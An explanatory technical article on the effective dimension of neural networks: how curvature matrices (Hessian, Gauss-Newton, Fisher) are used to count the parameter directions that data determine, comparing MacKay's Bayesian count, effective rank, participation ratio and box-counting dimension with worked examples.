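# Effective dimension in stochastic optimisation: measuring model complexity from curvature and using it to steer training

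## Curvature, noisy gradients and why counting parameters is not enough

In machine learning and statistics, a model's effective dimension is an estimate of how many directions in its parameter space noticeably affect its predictions. A neural network can have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), but most ways of changing them may leave its predictions almost unchanged. Researchers compute effective dimension from curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

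Effective dimension entered the statistics of curve fitting in 1979, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992, according to the short history in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020). Interest revived because modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well on new examples, which is hard to explain if the parameter count measures complexity. Some recent work also uses effective dimension during training to adjust the training algorithm.

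### Loss, learning rate and noise

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions miss the right answers. For parameters $\theta$ and $n$ training examples it is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the prediction for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the mismatch between them. The usual penalties are squared error, for predicting quantities, and cross-entropy, for choosing among classes. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class.

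Statisticians call $L$ the empirical risk because it covers only the collected examples. The expected risk is the average loss over everything the same source could produce. Practitioners cannot compute it exactly, so they estimate it on test examples kept out of training. The difference between the expected and the empirical risk is the generalisation gap, and much of the interest in effective dimension comes from the hope of predicting that gap from the training data alone.

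To lower the loss, gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Going through all $n$ examples for every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its usual mini-batch form therefore picks a small random batch $B$ each time:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

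The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but each batch's gradient differs from it by a random amount. This gradient noise is closely related to curvature.

### Three matrices that measure curvature

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. With $k$ parameters it has $k$ rows and $k$ columns, and its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$. Its use is that it describes the loss near a given point. At a minimum the slopes are all zero, and a small move $\delta$ changes the loss by about

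$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

A matrix like this has $k$ perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Moving a distance $t$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda t^2$, so the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. With $\lambda = 100$, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, which is a lot for a typical loss. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the same move raises it by 0.0000005, which is too little to distinguish the two parameter settings using a training set of ordinary size. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss bends downwards in that direction, so the point is not a minimum. The full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

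Eigenvalues also affect how gradient descent behaves. On a bowl-shaped loss, each full-gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is tiny, that distance barely changes. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the loss grows without bound.

The Hessian of a network is awkward to work with, and people often replace it with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The chain rule shows where that matrix comes from. For one example,

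$$H = J^\top A\,J + \sum_a r_a \nabla^2 f_a$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, $A$ holds the second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the outputs, and $r_a$ is the slope of the penalty with respect to output $a$. The first term, averaged over the examples, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second contains the network's own second derivatives, and for squared error $r_a$ is simply the prediction minus the target. As the fit improves, that term fades, which is why Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, use the Gauss-Newton matrix as a stand-in that gets more precise as the loss falls. Cross-entropy is less clean. In the two-class case $A$ equals $p(1-p)$, with $p$ the predicted probability, so the first term fades too once the network is confident.

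The third matrix, the Fisher information matrix $F$, comes from statistics and applies when the network's outputs define a probability for each possible label. It is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. (Using the training labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.) The Fisher matrix measures how much the predictions change, whatever the correct answers are. For a small move $\delta$, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions before and after the move.

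For squared error and for cross-entropy with the usual softmax output, the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in their tutorial on curvature approximations, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, that the matrix $A$ does not depend on the label for these two losses, so it makes no difference whether the label comes from the data or from the model. The Hessian equals both matrices only when the second term above is zero, as it is for a model that is linear in its parameters or a network that fits every training example exactly.

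At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the covariance of the individual examples' gradients is the average of their outer products. This average is the empirical Fisher, which is close to the true Fisher if the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs. Gradient noise should therefore be strongest in the directions of high curvature. Several groups have derived or measured this, according to *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, which limits the approximation to the neighbourhood of minima and to the flat directions.

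### A million parameters and one direction

Maddox and colleagues mention in passing a degenerate model whose prediction is a sum of its parameters. It is worth working through, since the whole case against parameter counting is already in it. Let

$$f = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_k$$

and use the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. Every second derivative equals 1, so the Hessian is a $k \times k$ matrix of ones. One of its eigenvalues is $k$, and the eigenvector that goes with it raises all the parameters by the same amount. The other $k-1$ eigenvalues are exactly zero. They belong to changes that cancel out, such as adding 5 to $\theta_1$ and taking 5 from $\theta_2$.

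Now set $k$ to a million. More data do not help: a billion observations would give a very good estimate of the sum and no information at all about how to divide it among the parameters. By any sensible standard this is a model with one parameter. (The one non-zero eigenvalue does grow with $k$, although the function is no more complicated than before. Anyone who reads the size of the curvatures, and not only how many there are, should be uneasy about that.)

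Milder versions of this model are common. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) notes that the Hessian of a linear model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, where $d$ is larger than $n$, has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues. With 100 examples and 10,000 parameters, at least 9,900 directions are completely flat on the training data, and adding parameters adds more of them.

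The count can also mislead when the data do determine every parameter. In *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) distinguish what a family of models can express from the complexity of the function that training selects. Their example is the quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$, which is a straight line only if the fitted $a$ is zero. Wilson compares polynomials on three regression problems. A 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of the term did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size. The two 15th-order polynomials have the same number of coefficients, so the count cannot explain any difference in their performance.

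None of this makes the raw count useless. It fixes the memory bill, and it is a ceiling that effective dimension cannot exceed.

### What the spectrum of a trained network looks like

The number of flat directions in a real network has to be measured, because real networks are less degenerate than the sum and less simple than a linear model. The standard picture dates from before 2020. Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessians of small trained networks in 2016 and 2018 and found many eigenvalues close to zero and a few large outliers, roughly one per class. Ghorbani, Papyan and others then found much the same in larger networks.

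*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reports that many eigenvalues remain near zero even when the examples far outnumber the parameters, and even in the Hessian of the expected loss. The usual explanation, a shortage of data, cannot account for this. If the network has a single output, each example adds at most one non-zero eigenvalue to the Gauss-Newton matrix, which guarantees many zeros only when there are more parameters than examples. Much of the flatness must then come from the model, as in the sum of parameters. Arjevani attributes it to symmetry. Near the trained network lies a slightly altered and highly symmetric set-up, whose symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and others to be exactly equal. Undoing the alteration spreads these groups out a little. For networks that sort points into $k$ clusters, the symmetric version has only $2k-1$ eigenvalues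 clearly away from zero, which is 29 for the 15 clusters in one worked case. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks, with sketches for larger types.

Linear networks, which are stacks of layers with no nonlinearity in between, are a simpler example of the same thing. However many layers it has, a linear network just multiplies its input by a single matrix. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, but that matrix has only 7,840 entries, so at most 7,840 directions can affect the predictions. Singh and colleagues derive formulas for the individual curvatures, and on three image datasets the predictions for the ten largest got closer to the measured values as training went on. But their upper bound on the number of non-zero eigenvalues, 1,000 for these sizes, looks too low, because it leaves out cases where a singular value (a stretching factor)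 of the first layer is zero and that of the second is not. The curvature in those cases is still positive.

The two-part picture is only approximate. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that the eigenvalues in well-trained image networks and language models follow a power law, with the $j$-th largest roughly proportional to $j^{-s}$ for some exponent $s$. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) tries to explain the exponent as the product of two numbers, one measuring how curvature lines up with the gradients and the other how quickly the gradients diminish across directions.

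The evidence is thinner for the largest models. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on a set of Wikipedia text. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which means the model was not at a minimum of the loss on that text. OpenAI has not published the training data, so the text may not represent it, and Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, on a sample of its own training data, they did find isolated large eigenvalues, and using 30 times as much data barely changed the spectrum.

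Exceptions also occur at small scale. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, describes networks with mainly negative spectra and attributes them to outside manipulation of the gradients during training. Theory does not guarantee the usual shape either. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, showed that even models with a single layer of weights can have one or several bulks of eigenvalues, with outliers on either side, depending on the data, the model and the loss.

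### Two uses for the spectrum

One use of the curvature spectrum is to measure a model's complexity. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with fewer strongly curved directions presumably has fewer combinations of parameters determined by the data, and Maddox and colleagues argue that it should do better on new examples. The other use is to adjust the learning rate or another optimiser setting as the spectrum changes during training. Granziol and Juarev list both among the reasons for measuring curvature in large models: monitoring a run for instability, and designing optimisers whose schedules depend on curvature. The second use is riskier because a misleading measurement during training changes the model, whereas one made afterwards only leads to a wrong opinion about it.

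Reducing a long list of eigenvalues to one number is hard when they follow a power law, because the number of eigenvalues that count as large depends on the threshold. If there were a clean gap between the large eigenvalues and the rest, any threshold inside the gap would give the same count. But if the eigenvalues fall off as $1/j$ and the largest is 1,000 times the threshold, 1,000 directions count. A threshold ten times smaller gives 10,000 for the same network and the same data.

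## Counting the directions that the data determine

A hard threshold gives full weight to a curvature just above it and none to a curvature just below it. MacKay's effective dimension blurs that edge. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ contributes a fraction between 0 and 1, and the count is the sum of the fractions:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

An eigenvalue far above $z$ adds almost 1, one far below it adds almost 0, and an eigenvalue equal to $z$ adds exactly 1/2. Many other formulas would do the same, but this one is preferable because it follows from Bayesian regression, where $z$ has a definite meaning.

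### From a prior to a count

Suppose each of $n$ observations is a weighted sum of $k$ known inputs plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The weights are the parameters $\theta$. In matrix form the model is $y = \Phi\theta + \text{noise}$, where $\Phi$ has one row per observation and one column per parameter.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses what one believes before seeing any data. Here the prior for every parameter is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/z$. Statisticians call one divided by the variance the precision, so $z$ is the prior precision, and a large $z$ is a strong belief that the parameters lie close to zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observations to give the posterior, which expresses what one should believe afterwards. Minus the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

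$$M(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y - \Phi\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{z}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and its matrix of second derivatives is

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi + zI$$

Because $M$ is quadratic, the posterior is exactly a normal distribution and $A$ is its precision matrix. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi/\sigma^2$, the part of the curvature that comes from the data. Adding $zI$ leaves the eigenvectors alone and raises every eigenvalue by $z$. Along eigenvector $i$, then, the variance was $1/z$ before the data arrived and is $1/(\lambda_i+z)$ afterwards. The data have removed this share of it:

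$$1 - \frac{1/(\lambda_i+z)}{1/z} = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

The shares add up to $N_{\text{eff}}$, which MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, interprets as the effective number of parameters that the data determine. MacKay also shows that the most probable parameter value along each eigenvector equals the ordinary least-squares value multiplied by the share, $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+z)$. A direction with a share of 0.99 therefore keeps nearly all of its least-squares estimate, while a share of 0.01 shrinks the estimate almost to zero, the prior mean.

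Take a model with five parameters whose curvatures are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The shares for three values of $z$ are:

| Curvature | $z=10$ | $z=1$ | $z=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| **Effective dimension** | **1.51** | **2.50** | **3.49** |

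At $z=1$ the total prior variance is 5, one unit for each parameter, and the posterior variances add up to 2.50. The data have therefore removed half of the prior variance, and the two steepest directions account for 1.90 of the 2.50 removed.

For a neural network the derivation is only an approximation. The usual approach treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters and takes its precision from the Hessian. This can go wrong when the posterior has several peaks. It also goes wrong if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, because their contributions to the count no longer lie between 0 and 1. For example, a curvature of $-0.9$ with $z=1$ contributes $-9$ directions.

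### What $z$ stands for in practice

The second term of $M$ is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. In gradient descent, it shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Using a prior with precision $z$ leads to the same parameters as using the matching weight decay.

"Matching" takes some care, because engineers usually add the penalty to the average loss and not to the total. If the training objective is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$ plus $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, then multiplying it by $n/\sigma^2$ gives $M$, with $z = nc/\sigma^2$. The curvatures grow by the same factor. If $h_i$ is an eigenvalue of the average loss, then $\lambda_i = nh_i/\sigma^2$ and

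$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z} = \frac{h_i}{h_i+c}$$

The noise and the number of examples cancel, so $z$ should equal the weight decay coefficient when the eigenvalues come from the average loss. Using the prior precision instead gives the wrong count. With 1,000 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a weight decay of 1, the prior precision is 1,000. If the five curvatures above came from the average loss, dividing each by itself plus 1,000 and summing would give 0.10 directions instead of 2.50.

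Maddox and colleagues leave the noise variance out of their formula for how much the posterior contracts, which is correct only if that variance is 1. Noisier data determine the parameters less precisely. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 100 reduces the total-loss curvature along a direction from 100 to 1, and with $z=1$ the direction's contribution to the effective dimension falls from 0.99 to 0.50.

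In the five-direction example, every tenfold change in $z$ moves the count by almost exactly one, because successive curvatures differ by a factor of ten. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind has the same effect as dividing $z$ by ten, since it multiplies every $\lambda_i$ by ten and leaves the prior unchanged. Determining each further direction in this model therefore requires ten times as many observations as the one before.

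For power-law spectra, the count still grows with the size of the model, although slowly, even with the gradual threshold. If $z$ is set to the threshold that counted 1,000 directions in the earlier $1/j$ spectrum, the $j$-th direction contributes $1000/(1000+j)$, and for a model with a million parameters the sum is about 6,900. Only about 690 of that comes from the 1,000 directions above the threshold. The rest comes from a long tail of directions that the data barely determine, each adding a little. With ten million parameters, the total rises to about 9,200.

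A modeller can estimate $z$ from the data. MacKay fitted a noisy curve with 60 evenly spaced bumps, using one parameter for the height of each. A prior precision of 6,000 made the curve too flat to fit the data, and a very small one made it swing widely to follow the noise. The data were most probable under a value of 2.5, with a range of uncertainty from 1.3 to 5.0. That uncertainty is tolerable, because moving $z$ across the same range changes the count for the five curvatures above only from 2.39 to 1.81. Training a network without weight decay provides no such basis for setting $z$, so someone has to choose it.

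### Degrees of freedom and fitted noise

The physicist Stephen Gull began the Bayesian use of the count in 1989, when he applied it to image reconstruction. MacKay credits the whole framework to Gull and John Skilling. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* applies the count to neural networks and includes a method for choosing the weight decay.

Statisticians reach the same sum without any prior. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and its predictions are a fixed matrix times the observed labels:

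$$\hat{y} = S\,y, \qquad S = \Phi\big(\Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma^2 z I\big)^{-1}\Phi^\top$$

The $i$-th diagonal entry of $S$ is how much the prediction for example $i$ changes when that example's label increases by one unit. The sum of these entries, the trace of $S$, measures how closely the fit follows its own labels, and textbooks call it the effective degrees of freedom. In terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, the trace is again $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+z)$.

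The count is related to overfitting because a parameter that the data determine also fits part of the noise, since fitting does not separate noise from signal. This is why the usual formula for the standard deviation divides by $n-1$ and not $n$, as estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom. MacKay generalises the rule by estimating the noise variance as the sum of squared errors divided by $n - N_{\text{eff}}$. With 100 observations and the five-direction model at $z=1$, the divisor is 97.5. Dividing by 95, as if each of the five parameters used a full degree of freedom, would overestimate the noise.

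Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, turned the same idea into a formula for the gap between training and test error that also covers nonlinear models:

$$\text{test error} \approx \text{training error} + \frac{2\sigma^2\,p_{\text{eff}}}{n}$$

Here the errors are mean squared errors and $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the trace of a generalised version of $S$. For the same 100 observations with noise variance 1, the formula predicts a gap of 0.05 with an effective count of 2.5 parameters and 0.10 with the raw count of five. It assumes that the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels, so it does not cover the harder case of new inputs.

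An experiment by Moody gives reason for caution when applying the eigenvalue sum to a network. The data were sets of 50 points from a sum of three S-shaped curves plus noise, and the model was another sum of three such curves, trained with weight decay. Moody measured the training and test errors over ten training sets, then solved the formula for $p_{\text{eff}}$ to get the number of parameters implied by the gap between them. The full count, which includes the model's nonlinearity, agreed with this number to within experimental error. The simpler count, which treats the model as linear near the solution and needs only eigenvalues, agreed only when the weight decay was very large. The experiment covers one tiny model, but it shows that the linear approximation can fail even with three curves.

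### At most one direction per observation

A linear model with $n$ training examples has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues, and similarly, in Bayesian terms, $n$ observations can determine at most $n$ directions. For models with $k > n$ parameters and the same independent prior on each, Maddox and colleagues state that the posterior variance equals the prior variance in at least $k-n$ perpendicular directions.

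The reason is short. The matrix $\Phi$ has $n$ rows, so if $k$ is larger than $n$ there are at least $k-n$ perpendicular directions $v$ for which $\Phi v = 0$. Moving the parameters along such a direction changes no prediction on the training data:

$$\Phi(\theta + tv) = \Phi\theta$$

The observations are therefore equally probable wherever one stands along $v$, and Bayes' rule has nothing to update. In terms of the count, those directions have $\lambda=0$ and add exactly zero. The prior has to be uncorrelated across directions for this to work. If one believed beforehand that two parameters were nearly equal, then learning about one of them would also narrow down the other. (An observation here means a single number. A model that predicts $K$ numbers per example can determine up to $nK$ directions.)

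Maddox and colleagues fitted a regression with 200 wave-shaped features, adding observations one at a time. The effective dimension of the posterior covariance, which measures the remaining uncertainty, fell linearly and then levelled off towards zero, while that of the Hessian rose to a limit. They found the same trends in a small Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units.

The undetermined directions have no effect on the training predictions, by construction, but they can affect predictions on new inputs. Suppose that the last column of $\Phi$ is zero for every training example. The data then give no information about the last parameter, yet the prediction for a new example with a 1 in that column depends on it. Whether real networks have many directions like this is an empirical question. In one reassuring experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained a network of 2,181 parameters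 to separate two-dimensional points arranged in a spiral, then moved the parameters a distance of about 10, half the length of the whole parameter vector, within the 500 flattest directions. The classifier labelled every point as before, including points away from the training data. Moving the parameters by 0.1 within the three steepest directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes. With only two input dimensions, though, a new input has few ways to be very different from the training inputs.

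### The rank of the Hessian as a ceiling

The rank of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues is the number of its positive eigenvalues. In the running example the rank is 5, whatever $z$ is. Each term of the sum is less than 1, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is always below the rank, and it approaches the rank as $z$ goes to zero. At $z = 0.001$, the five-direction model has $N_{\text{eff}} = 4.90$.

For linear networks the rank follows from the architecture. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, proved that the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank

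$$q\,(r + K - q)$$

where $r$ is the number of independent input dimensions, $K$ is the number of outputs, and $q$ is the smallest of $r$, $K$ and the hidden widths. This is also how many independent numbers it takes to write down a $K \times r$ matrix of rank $q$, which is all that a linear network can compute.

For the earlier network with 79,400 weights, $q$ is 10 and the rank equals the limit of 7,840 already found, provided that no input dimension is redundant. Narrowing the hidden layer from 100 units to 5 gives a network with 3,970 weights and a rank of 3,945, so only 25 directions are flat. These directions arise because multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible $5\times5$ matrix, and the second layer's by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged.

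The full Hessian has a larger rank during training, because the network's own second derivatives add directions of their own. Singh and colleagues found that

$$2qM - Lq^2 + q\,(r+K)$$

matched the measured rank exactly, where $M$ is the total number of hidden units and $L$ is the number of weight layers. (What they prove is an upper bound, which for this network is higher by 100.) With 100 hidden units the rank is 9,740. With 1,000 hidden units the number of weights rises tenfold to 794,000, but the rank only rises to 27,740. Weights grow with the products of neighbouring widths and the rank grows with their sum. As the network approaches the best linear fit, the extra part disappears and the rank drops back to 7,840 in both cases.

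Strict rank is not informative for nonlinear networks. For a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and set negative ones to zero, Singh and colleagues prove only that there is at least one flat direction per active unit, which comes from scaling up the unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor. For the 79,400-weight network, this gives an upper bound on the rank of 79,300. Most of those eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. When the group rebuilt the Hessian of a small ReLU network from its leading eigenvectors, keeping only as many as the formula for linear networks gives, the error was 0.002%. The formula therefore still describes how many eigenvalues are large, but counting them again requires a threshold, which strict rank does not.

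### Effective rank and participation ratio

Two other counts avoid the choice of $z$ by comparing the eigenvalues with each other. The effective rank is the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the largest. The participation ratio is the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

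Both equal the number of directions if all the curvatures are the same, and both fall to 1 if one direction has all the curvature. For the running example the effective rank is $111.11/100 = 1.11$, and the participation ratio is 1.22. The same matrix thus has 5 directions, 2.50 directions or barely more than one, depending on the formula. Maddox and colleagues remark that effective rank has a similar interpretation to effective dimension. Changing the spectrum a little shows how loose the similarity is:

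| Curvatures | Rank | $N_{\text{eff}}$ at $z=1$ | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 4 | 1.51 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 10,000, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 5 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01, five times | 5 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Deleting the best-determined direction in the whole model lowers MacKay's count by almost exactly one, as it should, but leaves the other two measures unchanged. Making the steepest direction a hundred times steeper lowers those two measures to 1, although the data determine the remaining four directions just as well as before. In the last row, the two ratios give a count of five directions even though the data, with this prior, have determined practically nothing.

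Effective rank and participation ratio measure how evenly the curvature spreads over the directions. Doubling every eigenvalue changes neither of them, which is useful for comparing matrices that have no common scale, or for deciding whether a few eigenvectors can summarise the whole matrix. Participation ratio is less sensitive to a single outlier, but in networks with a few very large eigenvalues both will be small almost regardless of the rest of the spectrum. Neither measure takes the amount of data into account, so neither can be used to count how many parameters the data have determined.

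### Effective rank in a generalisation bound

Vu (2026), in *Fisher Width*, derives a bound on the generalisation gap that includes the effective rank of the Fisher matrix, which is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. Vu calls this quantity the effective Fisher dimension, $d_F$.

The construction starts from Gaussian width, a standard measure of the size of a set. One picks a random direction, finds how far the set extends that way, and averages over many directions. Fisher width does the same after stretching the set by the square root of the Fisher matrix, so that a long distance means a large change in the model's predictions. For a ball of parameter settings with radius $\rho$, the result lies between $0.80\,\rho\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}F}$ and $\rho\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}F}$. Vu then shows that, with high probability, the generalisation gap anywhere in the ball is at most about

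$$\frac{L_F\,\rho\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\,d_F}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

up to a constant factor, plus a term that does not depend on the number of parameters. $L_F$ limits how fast the loss can change as the predictions change.

The product $\lambda_{\max} d_F$ is the trace. The running example has a trace of 111.11 and $d_F = 1.11$. Five equal curvatures of 22.22 have the same trace but $d_F = 5$, and the bound is identical for the same $L_F$. Vu limits the comparison to models with the same radius and the same largest eigenvalue, and under those conditions a smaller $d_F$ does tighten the bound. But the largest eigenvalue varies greatly between networks, so $d_F$ alone does not predict how tight the bound is.

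Flat directions cause a second difficulty. The theory assumes that the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues, which rules out most overparameterised networks. For softmax regression, a linear classifier, Vu guarantees a value of $L_F$ proportional to one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, so the value is ten times larger when that eigenvalue is 0.01 than when it is 1. Flatness therefore loosens the bound, even though it should make a model simpler.

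The experiments use linear models on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits. In the ten-digit classifier the gap shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and all 28 average results lay below a line proportional to Fisher width over $\sqrt{n}$. This is weak support, because Vu chose the line's slope to fit those same results. Awkwardly, weight decay also increased the measure in the classifier that separates zeros from ones. Fisher width over a ball of fixed size rose from 0.028 without weight decay to 8.25 with the strongest setting, because a heavily penalised model is less confident and a less confident classifier has a larger Fisher matrix. In MacKay's formula, by contrast, a larger $z$ always lowers the count for a given spectrum. Vu leaves for future work a systematic test of whether $d_F$ predicts generalisation better than the number of parameters.

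## Counting at a chosen resolution with the Fisher matrix

MacKay's count depends on a prior, or on weight decay acting as one. A model trained without either still has a natural resolution, because a finite dataset determines its parameters with limited precision. In a well-behaved model the error of an estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ observations cannot distinguish two parameter settings much closer together than that. Several groups have based a count on this limit. They treat the model as a geometric object, cover it with boxes about $1/\sqrt{n}$ wide, and calculate a dimension from the number of boxes.

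### Box-counting dimension

A line segment of length 1 takes $1/\varepsilon$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$ to cover, a unit square takes $1/\varepsilon^2$, and a unit cube takes $1/\varepsilon^3$. The dimension is the exponent, and dividing logarithms recovers it:

$$\dim = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{|\log \varepsilon|}$$

Here $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of boxes. Mathematicians use this definition mostly for fractals, whose exponent need not be a whole number. For a statistical model, the value before the limit matters. For example, a ribbon of length 1 and width 0.01 is narrower than a box of side 0.1, so ten boxes in a row cover it and the ratio of logarithms is 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the ribbon is 1,000 boxes long and ten wide, which makes 10,000 boxes and a ratio of 1.33. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ the ratio is 1.67, and it reaches 2 only in the limit. Like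 the ribbon's width, a weakly curved direction in a neural network adds to the count only at a fine enough resolution.

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, carried this idea over to statistical models, with the Fisher matrix as the ruler. The length of a small move $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^\top F\delta}$, so two settings lie far apart if their predictions differ a lot, however close the parameters themselves are. The calculation begins by rescaling the matrix:

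$$\hat F(\theta) = \frac{d}{\text{average of } \operatorname{Tr}F}\;F(\theta)$$

The Fisher matrix is rescaled so that its $d$ eigenvalues, one per parameter, average 1 over the whole parameter space. Suppose that space is a cube with sides of length 1. At resolution $\varepsilon$, covering one side along an eigenvector with rescaled eigenvalue $\hat\lambda$ takes $\sqrt{\hat\lambda}/\varepsilon$ boxes, rounded up to a whole number. A direction with almost no curvature takes one box, so it adds nothing to the logarithm of the total count.

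Berezniuk and colleagues replace the rounding with a smooth expression, $\sqrt{1+\hat\lambda/\varepsilon^2}$, which is close to 1 for flat directions and close to $\sqrt{\hat\lambda}/\varepsilon$ for steep ones. They set $\varepsilon^2 = 2\pi/n$. The product over all directions is then the square root of a determinant, and with $\kappa = n/2\pi$ the effective dimension at scale $n$ is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2\log\left(\frac{1}{V}\int_\Theta \sqrt{\det\big(I+\kappa \hat F(\theta)\big)}\;d\theta\right)}{\log \kappa}$$

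The integral averages over the parameter space $\Theta$, whose volume is $V$, because the Fisher matrix usually varies with the parameters. If the matrix is constant, the formula reduces to a sum over directions, $\sum_i \log(1+\kappa\hat\lambda_i)/\log\kappa$.

For the spectrum 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01, the rescaled eigenvalues are 4.5, 0.45, 0.045, 0.0045 and 0.00045. The table compares the box count with MacKay's formula on these eigenvalues, using the matching threshold $z = 1/\kappa$.

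| Observations | $\kappa$ | Box count | MacKay's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 4.39 | 1.47 |
| 63 | 10 | 2.59 | 2.15 |
| 628 | 100 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| 62,832 | 10,000 | 3.34 | 4.79 |

MacKay's count rises steadily as data accumulate. The box count starts high, falls and then climbs slowly. The high start is an artefact, since dividing by $\log\kappa$ inflates everything if $\kappa$ is close to 1. The slow climb comes more from what the formula measures, which is how finely the data resolve each direction. In the last row, the direction with $\hat\lambda = 0.0045$ has a MacKay share of 0.98, so the data determine it almost completely. The box count gives it only 0.42, because about 7 distinguishable settings fit along it, compared with 100 along a direction of average curvature, and $\log 7/\log 100$ is 0.42.

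In small simulated networks, Berezniuk and colleagues found counts far below $d$ even for large $n$. For a network of 55 parameters, the count came close to 55 only when $n$ was far larger than 55.

### From quantum neural networks to a generalisation bound

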